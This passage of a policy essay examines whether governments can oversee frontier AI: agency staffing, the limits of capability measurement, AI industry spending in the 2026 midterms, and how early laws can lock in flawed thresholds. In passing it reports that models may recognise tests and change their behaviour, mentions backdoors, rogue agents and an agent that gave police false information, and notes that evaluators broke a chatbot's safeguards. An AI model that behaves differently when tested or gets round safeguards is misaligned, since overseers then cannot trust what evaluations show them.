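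Even with funding, though, governments are slow to build expertise. The Star puts the staff of the AI Security Institute (AISI) at roughly 100, while the institute reports more than 100 technical staff, not counting its policy and operations teams. According to Transformer, AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which would give CAISI about 30 people if AISI has 100. The European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on research funding and innovation policy rather than on supervising developers.

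Governments struggle to raise these numbers because they pay less than companies do. AISI pays everyone except its senior leaders at most £145,000 a year, and many of its researchers gave up multimillion-dollar packages to work there. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* puts the top of US federal pay at around $250,000 and calls this a fraction of what companies offer even the median AI specialist. Winter and Bullock add that slow procedures hold back hiring in the United States and the EU, and that EU agencies also face political pressure to balance staff nationalities.

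AISI shows that a sense of duty can make up for some of the difference in pay. But people who accept lower pay out of duty want to do useful work, and CAISI has been an unstable place to do it. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months after taking over, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The head of NIST has since also served as CAISI's acting director.

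### Measuring what a model can do

Even a well-staffed agency needs tests that can distinguish between models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, rates models by their *time horizon*. This is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Mythos at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

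METR's scale can't reliably distinguish a model that can do two days of skilled work from one that can do a month of it. If a law's duties depend on what a model can do, an agency might therefore be unable to show that a developer's model had reached the law's threshold.

The ceiling comes from the choice of tasks, and evaluators can raise it by writing longer ones. AISI has tested models on a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. But measuring a range of ability takes many tasks, and good long ones take time to build and check. IFP expects that an agency can use its tests for many years before they need major changes. METR's experience suggests that this is optimistic for tests of general ability. It revised its task suite in January 2026, and by May a model had reached the suite's limit.

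A low score can also be misleading. A model's performance depends partly on the software and tools around it, so testers who choose a poor setup will underestimate what it can do. IFP says evaluators have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it failed because the task was too hard or because the question was faulty. Testing for backdoors, hidden instructions that someone could later use to control a model, is still an open research problem.

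ABC News compares model testing with government crash tests, in which researchers run cars into walls and publish the results. AISI is studying whether AI models, unlike cars, can recognise a test and change their behaviour. If they can, a clean result might be a poor guide to what a model would do in use. Tests of agents, which act on their own outside a laboratory, are even less developed. 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale*, relaying the Associated Press, mentions an agent that sent Philadelphia's police false information about an unsolved murder. The article cites Sayash Kapoor's view that no standard process exists for testing the safety of such agents.

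### Speed

The release of Mythos tested how quickly the American government could react. Officials had received more than a year of warnings that AI models were approaching the ability to carry out large cyberattacks on their own. According to IFP, the White House hurriedly set up a task force in the days after the release, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends the country's critical infrastructure, still had no access to the model.

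Reorganising government can cause longer delays than slow procedure. After the new British government disbanded its science and technology department, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko told the House of Lords that such a change takes twelve months, equivalent to "three generations of frontier AI models", Computer Weekly reported. Parliament has also struggled to meet the government's experts. The House of Commons' Business and Trade Committee complained that AISI had left its request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months.

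Governments can act much faster when they control the system that needs changing. On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language many sites use. They did not need a developer's consent. Stopping or changing someone else's model requires knowledge, agreement between agencies and legal authority, each of which adds a delay.

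### Who has the power to act

Neither CAISI nor AISI can order a developer to do anything. No statute establishes CAISI or defines its duties, and it tests American models under voluntary agreements. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers under the AI Act.

The American government has strong powers, but the people who understand the models don't control how those powers are used. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend its newest models. CAISI had apparently tested one of them a few days earlier, but Transformer reports that these tests seem to have had little influence, and that the decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. The episode shows that a state with little oversight capacity can still stop a developer if it isn't required to have a good reason.

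In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. *CAISI Letter* (2026), from Senator Budd's office, asked the administration to let CAISI resume publishing its research. The letter also describes an executive order of 2 June that requires the Treasury and two security agencies to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share the results with developers and researchers.

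There are good reasons to classify some of this work, and the president's staff may know more than before. But the public and outside researchers will know less. Unless Congress obtains the classified results, most of the legislators who would have to write any AI law will also know less, so the legislature's capacity can shrink even as the executive's grows.

In October the administration planned to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. ABC News reports that critics fear officials might alter or mute findings to suit the AI industry. Others expect the move to give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. If CAISI still published its tests, outsiders could check whether the critics were right.

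In September leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact with President Trump. On 12 October Scott Kupor, vice chair of the president's new AI task force, said the government was considering how to verify companies' safety claims for itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Under one option, outside auditors would report to company boards, and officials would still be able to check and enforce compliance. By early November the administration had not said how it would monitor the pact.

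### When agencies run on AI

Agencies could also lose capacity by automating their own work. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this could weaken accountability. A legislature or court can question a human official about a decision, but an AI system may make decisions in ways too complex for people to review. Any review might then depend on more AI. Oversight boards could keep meeting but have little control over the systems that carry out policy. The law might also become too complicated for people to use without AI.

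Some governments have begun to use AI to draft rules. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the United Arab Emirates was setting up an office to write and amend laws with AI, and expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. In July 2025, the Washington Post reported that the Trump administration's cost-cutting team had built an AI tool to select federal regulations for repeal, and that the housing department had used it to decide on more than 1,000 sections of regulation in under two weeks. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model.

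In these cases people still approve the result, and American courts can strike down a rule if the agency fails to justify it. But a model can also write the justification, which may be persuasive without giving the actual reason for the choice. The amount of text is a more immediate problem. A thousand sections in two weeks is about a hundred every working day, and officials who approve text at that rate can't read it very carefully.

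One AI system can review another, much as auditors already use software to check accounts that other software produced. This works if people can verify a sample by hand and the two systems don't make the same mistakes. These conditions become harder to meet if no human can follow the work, or if one company supplies both systems.

Britain's government is already starting to depend on AI suppliers. Its new biosecurity initiative has £165 million of public money and will receive up to £200 million in AI credits and access from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). This gives public scientists tools they might not otherwise be able to afford, but part of the programme will rely on companies whose models the government also tests.

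### Evidence that oversight can improve

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best evidence that governments can keep up. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. Its staff use software to put thousands of questions to a model, too many for a team of that size to ask by hand. They recently got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

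Developers act on some of this work. AISI shares the problems it finds so that companies can fix them, and the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish with their models list vulnerabilities that AISI found. But developers can withdraw their cooperation. They get expert testing and some public credibility by cooperating, but those incentives would be weakest when a finding threatened an expensive release.

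The 2026 incidents also prompted governments to act. Britain announced another £120 million for AISI in October, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £40 million for a new unit to investigate incidents involving rogue agents. In the United States, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, and House members from both parties formed a caucus to assess the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on its response.

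OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause shows that disclosure and public pressure can change a developer's behaviour without a new law. It is weaker evidence that governments can oversee developers, because OpenAI decided when to stop and will decide when its safeguards are good enough.

Most of the American failures in 2026 came from small budgets, departing directors and political choices, all of which a later government could reverse, but money alone may not solve the measurement problem. Britain is a better test of whether automation itself erodes oversight, because AISI has a larger budget and the cooperation of developers. If those resources let it keep finding serious flaws before models reach the public, the decline is avoidable. If it still falls behind, the case for early law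 becomes stronger, although that law would need to work without an agency that fully understands the models.

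## How the AI industry gains political weight while lawmakers learn

A legislature that wants to protect citizens and has agencies that understand AI well could still fail to pass a rule because the companies the rule would bind have become too powerful. Steven Callander (2024), in *Regulating AI*, explains how this might happen. His short chapter has no data, but it breaks a general fear of lobbying into testable steps.

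### A race between learning and growth

Callander begins with how governments learn what a technology does. Laboratory tests reveal some harms, but effects on society mostly appear once many people use the technology. Wider use also makes the industry larger and better able to block rules it dislikes, so legislators may no longer be able to pass the right rule by the time they know what it is.

Lawmakers could avoid this by passing the rule while the companies are still small, but they would face Collingridge's dilemma, because nobody would know yet which rule is best. Other economists ask whether a government can learn about harms before they happen, while Callander asks whether a government that learned in time would still have the power to act.

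Growth doesn't automatically give an industry political power. Callander follows the economist Mancur Olson, who thought politicians respond more to organised groups that can deliver votes than to general opinion. The number of votes an industry can deliver depends on how many people it and the businesses around it employ, its public sympathy, its money, and where its supporters live. An industry with a factory in every state can pressure far more senators than one that employs the same number of people in a single city.

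By these measures, AI companies are an unusual interest group. They have a great deal of money, but few voters may depend on a product that sells because it reduces the need for staff. That could change if enough businesses come to rely on AI and fear losing it.

The first step of the argument has exceptions. Some of the most alarming evidence of 2026, including the break-ins at the Australian health portal and Hugging Face, came from training and testing rather than public use. Callander accepts that where a laboratory can reveal a harm, regulators should look for it before they let the industry flourish. Regulators may be able to test a model's hacking ability this way, but no laboratory test can reveal how AI will affect wages or elections.

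### How early companies could fix the technology in place

Callander's second claim is about *path dependence*, in which an early choice makes it harder to switch to alternatives later, even better ones. Laws can cause it, but Callander thinks companies' political activity can too, even if the government never regulates AI's harms. The first companies in a market are also the first to gain political influence, and they can use it against competitors as well as regulators, for instance by lobbying for technical standards that suit their own products.

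Suppose the leading companies all built very large models, and a newcomer got similar results from many small ones. The leaders might persuade the government to buy only models that had passed tests designed for large systems. A newcomer that expected this would have a reason to build a large model too, and nobody would find out whether using many small ones was better.

Technologies also become locked in because companies get better at whatever they do first, but those skills are at least useful. Callander argues that political lock-in has no such benefit, because it only protects the companies that arrived early.

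He gives no example from AI, and the political fights of 2026 don't clearly provide one. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a key dispute between the industry's political groups is whether a national AI law should override state laws. The outcome affects how strict the rules are, but it doesn't obviously favour one way of building AI over another.

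### Money in the 2026 midterms

Callander cites cryptocurrency as an example of what a new industry can do in politics. It became the largest political contributor of the 2024 US election cycle. AI investors and executives copied its method for the 2026 midterms by funding super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building up a huge fund, punishing candidates who want rules the industry opposes, and giving money to potential allies in both parties.

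AI money went to two opposing political networks. Leading the Future favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which has significant support from Anthropic, favors stronger safeguards.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) reports that Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and that 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races undecided at the time. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower total of $79 million for House and Senate seats only. Leading the Future also spent over $2 million on the Florida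 governor's race, which explains a little of the difference.

The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because candidates in safe seats would have won anyway. The newsletter writer Molly White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that candidates backed by Fairshake, the main crypto super PAC, won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The AI networks mostly avoided close races after the primaries. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

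Two committees linked to Leading the Future made the largest of those bets, spending $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. But Stan reports that in the closest races, most of the Republicans whom either AI network supported lost. If candidates on both sides of the AI dispute lost, a national swing against Republicans probably explains more of the losses than the candidates' views on AI do.

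The biggest fight between the networks was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future may have helped defeat Bores without gaining a vote against future AI laws.

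That result also cost it a donation from Brockman, who had already given $25 million and backed out of giving the same amount again after OpenAI employees objected. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Spending on this scale could still deter other legislators from writing AI bills. Nobody can count the bills they decide not to write, but two prominent authors of state AI laws, Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won House seats with Public First's help.

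Winning candidates don't necessarily do what their donors want. Byron Donalds, whom Leading the Future backed for governor of Florida, supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

But blocking a law takes much less support than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. An industry that opposed rules could lose most of the elections it entered and still get its way if 41 senators or the president agreed with it. The results are therefore better evidence about the industry's power to choose members of Congress than about its power to stop a bill.

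The super PAC totals also leave out much of the money that technology executives gave. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts Andreessen and Horowitz's contributions at $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and those of Brockman and his wife at $50 million. NDTV Profit puts Elon Musk's spending on the election at more than $445 million. Musk owns an AI company but also has interests in rockets, cars and satellites, so it is hard to say how much of this is AI money. None of these sums includes lobbying between elections.

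### What voters said about AI

Lau and colleagues report an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said they had given heavy weight to AI and data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI companies use to train and run models, when choosing candidates. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe the question as one about data centres, which 23% of voters called a "crucial" factor and another 33% a "major" one. They also report that 76% would oppose a new data centre in their community. The same poll found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit.

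Voters can care about an issue without changing their vote because of it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that over half of voters considered data centres a major factor, but not the most important one. Most Republicans didn't want a data centre nearby either, but they still mostly voted Republican. In a separate analysis of its exit polls, CBS News (2026) attributed Republican losses to the economy. The poll therefore can't show how many seats changed hands because of AI.

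Local ballot measures show voters' views on data centres more clearly than party elections do, because voters don't have to choose a party at the same time. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But someone may oppose a data centre because of electricity prices or water use and have no opinion about whether AI developers should submit to audits. Legislators therefore can't tell from these votes alone whether voters want rules on frontier models.

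Politicians began responding before the election. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the centre of AI development. In 2026 he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for data centres. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who said his pause existed in name only and promised a moratorium. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

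This is compatible with Callander's account of politics. He thinks politicians can ignore voters on an issue that won't affect how people vote, which gives organised groups a chance to influence policy. If enough people base their votes on AI, companies lose much of that advantage and can't easily buy back public sympathy.

The cryptocurrency industry's experience also suggests that an industry's influence can fall. Fairshake took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024. The industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning in 2026, but he won. White argues that crypto committees get much of their leverage from lawmakers' fear of them, and that lawmakers now have less reason to fear them.

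Callander's claim is about a trend, so one election can't test it, though it can show that a well-funded industry doesn't always get the candidates it wants. A test would take several elections in which the industry had grown and more voters depended on its products. Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028.

### Whether public pressure could grow faster

Callander expects delay to favour the industry, but in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that it may improve legislators' chances of passing a strong law. He expects governments to adopt stricter and broader rules as companies deploy more powerful systems and more people fear losing control of them.

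Barnett was responding to writers who assumed that society would barely notice the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that no event would ever make it obvious to everyone that it was time to act. Barnett thinks this makes sense if AI has few visible effects until a sudden takeover, but he expects AI's abilities to improve noticeably over years, so that people can study failures and respond to them.

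He also discusses a scenario by Marius Hobbhahn in which the public forgets serious AI incidents as quickly as it forgets oil spills. Stefan Schubert replied that AI would frighten people more than oil spills do, because it is unfamiliar and keeps getting more powerful. The 2026 exit polls, which followed a year of AI-enabled hacks, fit Schubert's prediction better than Hobbhahn's scenario.

Barnett's early evidence has held up less well. In 2023 he cited President Biden's executive order on AI, Britain's AI safety summit and congressional hearings as signs that governments would act even while AI's economic effects were tiny. Public concern has since grown as he expected, but the order is no longer in force and Congress hasn't passed a binding law. His most specific forecast could still come true. He gave a 60% to 90% chance that the United States would require sensible tests for deception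 in the most powerful models by 2035.

Public pressure also depends on what people can see. Neighbours can see a data centre and protest against it, but the public can't tell when a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Voters also can't react to security incidents that companies miss or don't disclose. A disclosure law would make Barnett's prediction more likely to come true by giving the public more to respond to.

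His argument also depends on voters keeping their influence. Automation could increase public fear of AI for some years while slowly reducing the state's need for the people who are afraid. In that case, legislators might have a better chance to pass AI laws at first and then lose it.

Barnett expects governments to regulate AI anyway, so he worries more that they will pass hasty and badly designed rules. His example is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a US law that banned people from bypassing digital locks even when they weren't infringing copyright. Some critics think it discouraged research on encryption.

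### When developers ask for federal rules

Some developers have asked for federal rules, which complicates Callander's picture of an industry that wants to keep the government away. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for mandatory audits and for federal power to block releases. Leading the Future also wants a federal law, in the form of a national rulebook, but the main effect of that law might be *preemption*, meaning that it would displace state laws on the same matter.

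Amodei may simply be worried about what his company is building. Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First and, according to Sledge, stipulated that none of the money could be spent on elections. A company that only wanted fewer rules could have funded the other side. Amodei's proposed pause between models would also slow Anthropic down.

The less charitable reading is that large developers want to write the rules before someone else does. David Sacks made this charge when he called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, and it resembles Callander's warning about early companies that use standards against competitors. A pause of equal length for every developer would also slow Anthropic's rivals, and it would hurt a company in the lead less than one trying to catch up.

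A developer can be sincere and still propose rules that suit it, because it knows its own methods best. Legislators can judge a bill without knowing the developer's motive by checking which companies would bear the costs, whether small firms would be exempt, and what would happen to stricter state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised bill, for instance, would displace only less strict state laws, according to Lau and colleagues.

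### Two ways to keep the power to act

Callander offers two remedies. The first is to give an agency authority over AI before anyone knows what the rules should say. Congress would vote while the industry was still relatively weak, and the agency could write the rules later without another vote. Repealing that authority would usually take 60 votes in the Senate, so the procedure that now makes AI laws hard to pass would protect the agency.

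Congress could create a new agency or choose an existing one. Either way, a clear choice would stop companies from looking for the friendliest of several regulators. Callander also wants legislators to decide in advance whether lawyers, economists or engineers should run the agency. He asks how different the finance industry might look if Congress had created its consumer regulator before the industry's malpractice instead of after.

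Callander recognises the risk of *capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, and thinks a new agency dedicated to AI would reduce that risk. That isn't obvious, because such an agency would deal constantly with the same few developers, depend on them for information and compete with them for staff. An agency with wider duties would depend less on any one industry, but it might neglect AI.

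The 60-vote rule also protects an agency only from Congress. It would not have stopped the Trump administration from removing CAISI's director or halting its publications. An agency with duties set in law would be harder to silence than CAISI, but a president could still appoint a director who didn't want to use its powers, and Congress could underfund it.

Callander's second remedy is to limit only the kinds of market power that turn into political power. The government could keep the companies with the most money separate from those with the most workers and public goodwill, perhaps by splitting firms that train models from firms that build applications with them. He hopes that a divided industry could not overwhelm politicians, and that rival companies would reveal useful information as they lobbied against one another.

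The AI industry has already split over safety rules without such a law, and the split gave supporters of stricter rules a campaign fund as large as their opponents'. But both campaign networks promote AI and get most of their money from people in technology, and they might still unite against a tax on AI use or a limit on automation.

The hope for better information is also hard to reconcile with a paper that Callander co-wrote and cites. He and his co-author found that governments struggle to learn what companies know about potential harms because the companies hope to profit from AI, and that more competition makes this harder. Rivals may expose each other's weaknesses, but they have less reason to reveal a danger that all their products share.

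If lawmakers split up AI companies, investors and executives such as Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman could still fund campaigns from their personal fortunes. The companies would also oppose such a law, so legislators would need to pass it early, before they knew which parts of the industry would become powerful. Creating an agency would require less foresight, because it could start by collecting information and write stricter rules later.

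## How early rules can fix the wrong design in place

Besides creating an agency, most early AI laws would define which models or companies they cover and what those companies must do. Legislators would have to write these definitions while the technology was still changing. Critics of early law argue that a mistaken definition can outlast the technology it describes. If so, a legislature that hurries to pass a law while it still has the power may bind its successors to the wrong rule.

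### From a misjudgement to a lasting rule

The process starts when lawmakers misjudge the harm or the technology. In The Regulatory Review, Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall that authorities in the early days of steam trains worried that passengers would run out of oxygen above 20 miles an hour, but neglected the far more dangerous problem of exploding boilers.

A mistaken belief does little damage until someone writes it into a legal definition or threshold. Drafters need a test for who has to obey, and they often can't measure danger directly, so they choose something easier to check that seems to go with it, such as size or price. The test stays in the statute even if that measure later stops being a good indicator of danger.

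Companies then spend money to comply. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, call statutes "sticky" because businesses reorganise around them and compliance work creates groups that want it to continue. The result is *entrenchment*, which means a rule is hard to amend or repeal, either by design or because interests have formed around it. An auditor who checks compliance loses work if the rule is repealed, and a large company may want to keep an expensive rule that its smaller rivals can't afford.

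Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* gives the example of a 2024 Mississippi law that requires social networks to verify their users' ages. The small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and its competitor Mastodon said it lacked the means to comply.

Correcting a statute takes a new political majority. An agency can sometimes revise its own rules without one, but *Law Proofing the Future* describes how this has also become harder. American agencies now face so many procedural requirements that they avoid formal rulemaking and rely on guidance documents and informal enforcement. These methods are quicker, but they make it harder for the public to see what an agency is doing or to challenge it.

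Meanwhile, the rule may spread, because other legislatures copy the text or companies find it simpler to follow one large market's rule everywhere. Dickinson and Frazier's example is California's flammability standard for furniture, which in effect became national and put potentially toxic flame retardants into sofas across the country. California adopted it in 1975 and did not replace its test until 2013. But house fires were a familiar danger in 1975, so the case is better evidence that rules spread and persist than that legislators should wait for a harm to appear.

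Frazier and Ball would address the spread of state AI rules by banning them in favour of a single federal law. LawAI, the institute where Winter and Bullock work, replies that the preference for uniform rules is only a rule of thumb, which should be dropped when it stops producing better law. A federal law would also apply any drafting mistake in all fifty states at once, and leave no state with a different rule for comparison.

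Even voluntary guidance can become a fixed requirement. In *Here's What I Think We Should Do*, published on his own site, Ball complains that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is "quickly becoming a de facto law" because state legislation imposes it as a minimum standard. NIST wrote the framework as voluntary guidance, and Ball thinks it recommends almost every conceivable precaution. If guidance can become a requirement in this way, a legislature can't avoid the problem just by declining to pass a statute.

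Entrenchment can also stop partway. In late 2025, the European Commission announced that it would revise the EU's AI Act, which had not yet fully come into force. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser report that commentators saw the influence of the Trump administration, which had pressed for looser rules on large American companies. A mistake in an early law may therefore last for decades if it suits powerful companies, but it may not last long if they oppose it because it burdens them.

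### A law for digital tape

The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 shows how soon a definition can miss its target. Digital audio tape had made it possible to copy music without loss of quality, and record companies feared that people would make endless copies of copies. The Act required every digital audio recorder to include a system that allowed copies of an original but blocked copies of those copies. Makers also paid a royalty of 2% on recorders and 3% on blank tapes and discs. In return, the Act barred copyright suits over private copying with such equipment.

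Congress defined a recorder as a device whose recording function is designed or marketed primarily for copying music for private use. This left out personal computers, which people buy for many other reasons. In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a pocket-sized player for MP3 files, and the record industry sued because Diamond had neither included the copying controls nor paid the royalty. A federal appeals court ruled for Diamond in 1999 because the Rio took its files from a computer's hard drive, which the Act did not count as a music recording. By then huge numbers of people were copying music on computers, and the Act did nothing to stop them.

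Congress's lack of foresight was only part of the problem. The music, electronics and computer industries had bargained over the text, and the exemption for computers was part of the deal. With better forecasts, Congress might have known that computers mattered, but computer makers would also have had more reason to fight for their exemption.

The Act also failed because it regulated digital tape recorders, which few households bought, and left the better technology alone. It therefore did not trap the country in an inferior technology, which is the failure critics of AI law usually fear. The record companies were the main losers, because they had accepted a compromise that soon protected very little. Yet a rule that burdens almost nobody can survive because nobody has a reason to repeal it. The Act remains in force, and in 2020 another appeals court was still deciding whether it covered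 car stereos that copy CDs.

If Congress had waited until 1999, it would have seen the right target. But by then tens of millions of American homes had a computer, and adding copying controls to all those computers would have been very hard.

### The $100 million line

The definition in California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, looked doubtful even sooner. The bill applied to AI models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market cloud-computing prices. Its sponsors used the scale of training as a proxy for danger, reasoning that the largest models would have the most dangerous abilities.

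Three months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called V3, which it described as comparable to leading American models. DeepSeek reported that training had taken 2.788 million hours of chip time. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, this comes to $5.576 million, about an eighteenth of SB 1047's figure.

The number of operations was also far below the line. Engineers estimate it by multiplying six operations by the number of parameters a model uses for each token and by the number of tokens in its training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

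6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

That is about a thirtieth of 10²⁶.

The $5.576 million figure understates what it cost DeepSeek to develop V3. DeepSeek's report excludes earlier research and experiments, and because the figure is based on an hourly rental price, it also leaves out salaries and the cost of buying thousands of chips. Nor does it cover the further training needed to turn V3 into R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025. Building a rival company from nothing would cost far more.

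These omissions matter less for SB 1047 than for investors, because the bill also counted only the cost of the computation used to train a model, not a laboratory's total costs. By that measure, a company had produced a strong model for roughly 6% of the bill's threshold.

V3's low training cost didn't make the threshold wrong, because the sponsors were aiming at models more powerful than those on sale in 2024, and V3 was roughly level with those. The definition would have failed if a later model with dangerous abilities had also cost only a few million dollars to train. Newsom made a similar point in his veto message, warning that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

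Dickinson and Frazier have the opposite worry. They think a fixed computation threshold will cover more and more models as computing gets cheaper, until a rule meant for extreme cases applies to ordinary ones. SB 1047's price condition would have partly addressed this by exempting a training run of 10²⁶ operations once it cost less than $100 million. But it would also have exempted a dangerous model once it became cheap to train. A legislature can raise or lower the threshold, but reducing the risk of covering ordinary models increases the risk of missing dangerous ones, and vice versa.

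Leicht points out that such a number could also go out of date if future systems use a great deal of computation while working on a problem and comparatively little in their initial training. A law that counted only training computation would then measure a shrinking part of what makes a system capable.

Defenders of training thresholds can reply that a company knows how much computation it is about to buy, but nobody knows what a model can do until it exists. A rough filter may be good enough if other safeguards stand behind it. Ball, who had worked on screening orders for synthetic DNA in government, accepted this reasoning for biology when he spoke to Wiblin. He noted that if companies screen only sequences longer than 50 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, a terrorist can order pieces of 49 and join them. He still thought screening was worthwhile because intelligence agencies and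 disease surveillance might catch what it missed. The DeepSeek case is therefore a stronger objection to a law that relies on the threshold alone than to one that uses it to decide which companies should file a report.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

Ball thinks training thresholds will become outdated, and he would regulate companies instead of models. The choice matters for laws like the EU's AI Act, which puts duties on whoever provides a "general-purpose AI model" and adds more if the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

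This assumes a clear line between one model and another. But developers keep training their models after release, and other companies adapt them for their own products. Under the Act, a company that modifies someone else's model has duties only for the modification, but the Act doesn't say how large a change makes that company the provider of a new model.

Under European Commission guidelines of July 2025, a company generally becomes the provider of a new model if its modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a company that added 1.1 × 10²⁵ would count as a new provider, but one that added 0.9 × 10²⁵ would not. When the original developer does the extra work, the Commission generally treats the result as the same model.

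The guidelines give companies a usable answer, but they measure how much effort goes into changing a model rather than how dangerous the change is. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, can strip a model's safeguards for a tiny fraction of the model's original cost. A company that did this would stay far below the threshold, while one that spent heavily to teach a model Finnish might cross it.

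If the law regulated companies rather than models, many of these questions would disappear. A developer would have to give the public a security policy and honest incident reports covering everything it built, regardless of which releases it called new models. But a company-based law also needs a threshold, and one based on revenue might have missed DeepSeek, a hedge fund's offshoot that let anyone download its models for free.

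Some unclear definitions don't need an amendment. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that leading developers' duty to report serious incidents depends on one definition of uncertain scope. It recommends interpreting the definition in light of the law's purpose and strengthening incentives for voluntary reports. A regulator or court can broaden a vague phrase in this way, but it can't read a threshold of 10²⁵ as 10²⁴. Until a regulator or court decides what the phrase covers, companies may not know what the law requires of them.

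### Leaving it to the courts

Dickinson and Frazier prefer that legislators leave most of AI to the common law, the body of rules that judges develop case by case. Judges already ask whether someone negligently published a false and damaging statement, and they can ask the same about a company whose chatbot produced one. After an accident with an autonomous machine, they can ask whether its design was defective, whether the warnings were adequate and whether the operator was careless. The meaning of reasonable care changes with technology and professional practice, without anyone having to amend a definition. Lawsuits also reveal facts about failures that no drafter could have anticipated.

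Dickinson and Frazier's argument for general standards is persuasive when the alternative is a detailed technical specification, but one of their examples weakens it. The Copyright Act of 1976 protects works in any medium "now known or later developed", but they report that courts have still struggled to apply it to AI. Broad language can also contain assumptions about the technology of its day, even if they do less harm than a wrong number in a specification would.

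Courts also need an injured person who can identify the cause of the injury, such as somebody a chatbot has defamed. The argument for early law centres on a harm that nobody can sue over, which is that the state comes to need its citizens less.

A standard of care is also harder for officials to apply. A judge or regulator has to understand what precautions were possible to decide whether a developer took reasonable ones, whereas applying a numerical limit only requires checking a figure. Fixed limits therefore work better than standards when institutions are weakening, provided they limit the right thing, although standards adapt better to changing technology. Anyone who expects government to lose its expertise should be less confident that a duty of reasonable care will still be effective in twenty years.

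Dickinson and Frazier accept that weak agencies are a problem, but warn that a legislature which demands audits without paying for people to read them gets "only the appearance of oversight". They compare such audits to the environmental impact statements that US federal agencies must prepare, which cost $250,000 to $2 million on average, although the Government Accountability Office found little information about their costs and benefits. The warning is a good reason to fund expertise before imposing duties, but a weaker reason to wait, since expertise takes years to build.

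Legislatures can also write standards of care themselves. The final version of SB 1047 would have required developers whose models exceeded its threshold to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm. That duty might have remained sound for decades, even if the threshold had gone out of date within a year.

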